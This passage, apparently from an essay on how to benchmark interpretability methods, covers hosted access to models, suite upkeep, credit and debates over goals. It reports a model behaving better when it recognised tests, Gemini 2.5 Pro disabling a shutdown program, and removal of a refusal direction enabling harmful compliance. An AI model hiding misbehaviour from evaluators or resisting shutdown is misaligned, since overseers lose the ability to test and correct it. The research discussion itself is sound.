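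A more consequential example comes from Anthropic's usual pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal activity, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recount the case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and mention that several other directions also stopped the model from talking about being tested but did not bring out the misbehaviour. An outsider checking the result would have to repeat the experiment with many directions, including random ones.

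Outside testing of a model's behaviour doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with one of Anthropic's own assessments. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that a feature's label is accurate. Apollo Research (2026), which also tests models for dangerous behaviour, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Sharkey and colleagues add that companies publish their interpretability work selectively, so readers can't tell how typical the published results are.

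### Hosted access and embedded evaluators

One remedy is to let researchers run experiments remotely on a hosted model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced software for this. A researcher writes an experiment, such as replacing the output of one layer, on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which hosts the model. NDIF runs those steps during the model's calculation and returns only the values the researcher asked for.

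This already helps with open models. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, says that most academics can't run models above about 100 billion parameters because of the hardware and engineering involved. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, nearly six times the size of the largest model in AuditBench. A benchmark could use the Llama model without requiring every team to have its own cluster.

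Bau hopes companies will eventually offer closed models in the same way. To prevent theft of the weights, he would limit how much data can leave the host. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 2 terabytes, so a user who could download one gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days to copy it. The scores from 1,000 patching runs, at four bytes each, take only 4 kilobytes.

Misuse is a danger as well as theft. Nanda's team cites the claim that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its internal activity. If that is true, anyone who can delete that direction can make the model comply with harmful requests. A company would therefore have good reason to vet users and restrict what they can change, but some restrictions would rule out legitimate experiments.

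*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides when outsiders evaluate a proprietary system. In a benchmark, the company should not see the held-out tasks, and the organisers should not obtain the weights. Bau suggests neutral hosts that do not compete with either side, but so far all of NDIF's listed models have public weights.

An embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company with an employee's access, could run the hidden tasks there and publish only the scores. They could also test a feature's label on texts that the company did not choose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means. *Model access for third-parties* calls the difference between employees' and outsiders' access a "model access gap"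 and treats closing it as an urgent priority for safety researchers. Even if the evaluator had full access, readers would have to trust the evaluator's scores, and the company might limit what the evaluator can publish. The evaluator could make the scores easier to trust by running the same code on an open model, where anyone can check it.

### Keeping a suite up to date

Public weights are useful for a benchmark because nobody can recall them. Researchers can rerun an old evaluation years later, whereas a closed model may disappear when its developer retires it. Bau considers the permanence of public weights a danger, because a company cannot undo the misuse of a model it has released.

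The tasks still go out of date. Nanda's team says most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which often involve long written reasoning and tool use. Attribution patching, for example, needs a gradient, but a reasoning model usually picks each word partly at random, and an ordinary gradient cannot pass back through a random pick. The method therefore cannot directly trace how an internal value affects an answer a thousand words later.

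In a project supervised by Nanda's team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model and found something that a test of single-word predictions would easily miss. The models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could backtrack fairly well once "Wait" had been written, so they suspected that it mostly lacked the ability to identify when to backtrack. They then let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

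A new model also needs new tools. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's activations generally does not work on another's, and training a new one is expensive. Organisers are therefore tempted to choose models that already have tools, as Zhong and colleagues did with Gemma-2, but these are rarely the newest models. Publishing the answers also makes tasks unreliable as tests of AI agents, which may have memorised them.

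Organisers can replace models and tasks every year, but then they need a way to compare scores between years. Suppose last year's winning method scored 0.80 on the old model and this year's winner scores 0.65 on the new one. If last year's winner scores only 0.50 on the new model, the new method is an improvement despite its lower score, and the test has become harder. To find this out, organisers would have to rerun the best old methods at every update, which requires someone to keep the old code working.

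### Who pays, and who gets the credit?

Grants for maintaining benchmark tasks and answer keys are hard to find. The US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to launch NDIF, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, but that project provides shared computing, software and workshops, not benchmark tasks or answer keys.

Labour may be harder to fund than computing. Even when AI agents write the explanations cheaply, someone has to write and check the answer key. Maintenance includes repairs, like those Sheshadri and colleagues made after they planted a fault by accident. AI companies could easily pay for this work, but many also develop methods the suite would score. If they pay, someone else should choose the tasks and hold the secret ones.

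Academic credit tends to go to whoever first built a resource. NDIF, for instance, asks its users to cite a conference paper from 2025. A maintainer who joins three years later and corrects fifty answers may get no credit from those citations. A yearly contest partly solves this problem, because the organisers can publish the results, as Arad and colleagues did for the BlackboxNLP shared task, and could credit whoever did the maintenance that year.

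Researchers also get little credit for adopting stricter tests. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse models described earlier, says in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker ones. A team that adopts a somewhat stricter metric may work harder to get a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, so few people want to write such a paper.

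A step to a stricter test can look small to outsiders, as Gao's own work illustrates. Wang and colleagues' averages over three-name sentences still carry what those sentences share, such as roughly where the names are, so the circuit gets this information without having to compute it. Gao's team used averages over ordinary training text, which carry much less of it. Full causal scrubbing would be stricter still. Gao wants the field to value this kind of rigour more. A benchmark could help by scoring every circuit at each level of strictness and reporting the highest level at which it beats random circuits. The scores would then show when one method got further than the others, even if every method still scored zero on the hardest test.

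### The objection to leaderboards

Some researchers doubt that any score can do for interpretability what scores have done for the rest of machine learning. Zach Furman argues that understanding networks is not a "leaderboard sport". Researchers who build image classifiers can try ideas quickly and use weak statistics, because a public test of how many pictures their program labels correctly will expose the bad ideas. Nobody has a comparable test of whether researchers understand a network's internals. If interpretability researchers copy these habits, Furman says, they keep the weak statistics without the test that made them tolerable.

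Furman points to a series of methods that attracted great enthusiasm, then stalled when later work found that many of their insights were noise, easy to fake or true only in selected cases. He includes sparse autoencoders, though he thinks they may still have some promise. He also cites a study that applied standard neuroscience techniques to the 6502, an old computer chip whose workings are completely known. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information. He wants researchers to ask where they could be fooling themselves and to design a test that would reveal it, rather than use a leaderboard.

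The chip study partly undermines his argument, because the researchers could recognise the failure only by using a system with a known answer. One of InterpBench's developers replied similarly. The chip study recommends testing methods on systems that people already understand, and InterpBench was meant to do this for neural networks. On this view, researchers no longer have to anticipate every source of error and can concentrate on making the test network realistic enough.

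Furman agreed that this was a good line of research, but he did not think it removed the trade-off between realistic training and certainty about what the network learned. He did not consider the trade-off unsolvable, but he argued that nobody should skip the ordinary scientific checks and simply try to raise a score on InterpBench, as developers do with exam-style tests of language models.

InterpBench supports him on this, because someone had to investigate its networks to notice the small gradients that may have skewed its ranking. Gao is more optimistic about scores. He accepts that no interpretability metric is foolproof, but notes that AI capabilities have improved very quickly without an agreed definition of the final goal. The comparison is limited, because a capabilities test can have right answers even if nobody can define general intelligence. For most explanations the right answer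 is itself in doubt, so a leaderboard is more useful for rejecting methods than for certifying them.

### Different goals would produce different suites

Sharkey and colleagues, including both Casper and Nanda, list the field's goals and how to judge progress towards them among its unsolved problems. The disagreement became more explicit later in 2025.

Nanda's team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a practical safety goal and looks for a proxy task, which is a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. One reason was its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 working on. The team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but it could not say what a better score meant for anyone using them. It learned more by testing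 the prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

Gao still wants full understanding. He compares it to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. He also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, so researchers need knowledge that will outlast current models. A commenter replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a single answer about the model could be wrong because of some unexamined structure.

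The table shows how these aims, and the more modest one of partial understanding, could lead to different tests.

| Goal | Possible test | Could an entry win without looking inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse-engineering | Replace everything outside the explanation and check that the behaviour survives | No |
| Partial understanding | Use a hypothesis to find a small change to the prompt that stops a deception | Yes |
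| Practical usefulness | Remove a fault without damaging other abilities | Yes |

One of the DeepMind team's own investigations would score very differently on these three suites. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The investigation would do well in a practical suite, and also in one for partial understanding, because the hypothesis correctly predicted the effect of the new prompt. It would score zero in a reverse-engineering suite because the researchers didn't identify any of the model's internal parts.

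Critics worry that practical scores would crowd out the others. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, methods that read a model's internals must compete with black-box methods that have less overhead, so work survives by winning that competition rather than by producing understanding. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks whether the practical approach can do more than strengthen existing safety work. It contrasts this approach with full understanding, which might provide guarantees about a model. In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

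The DeepMind team's experience is good evidence against judging a tool only by reconstruction, but weaker evidence for judging it only by named practical targets. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for, and a suite in which every target is specified in advance would measure little of that usefulness. Practical tests can also mislead. In the team's example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they are about to lie could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real deception. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, prefers to use objective tasks mainly as a final check, because he has not found them very helpful during research.

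*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes combining the two aims by training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals, such as predicting the effects of altering them. In one version, part of the assistant compresses the model's internal activity into a short list of concepts, and another part must answer questions from that list alone. People can read the list and can often check the answers by experiment. Organisers could then score the assistant on questions that depend on internals and have measurable right answers. This would not satisfy Gao's standard, because the assistant might understand the model much better than anyone who reads its lists.

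### What money could fix

More money would make upkeep much easier, because it could pay for hosting large open models, retraining tools, rerunning old methods and hiring people to write new tasks. It would help less with closed models, because companies would still have to agree to give access and would still worry about theft and misuse. Rules that make access a condition of selling a model might achieve more than a larger grant. Credit for maintenance depends on what reviewers and hiring committees value, although stable salaries for maintainers would make it matter less.

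Organisers must also decide what counts as a correct explanation, which paying for more judges would not settle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined. If they are right, organisers have something real to measure. But they would still need rules for deciding how much detail is enough and for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, which Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

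Organisers could use some of the money to find out how much this uncertainty matters in practice. They could ask a supporter of full reverse-engineering and a supporter of the practical approach to grade the same explanations independently. Where the grades agree, organisers could use them in the suite before the philosophical question is settled.
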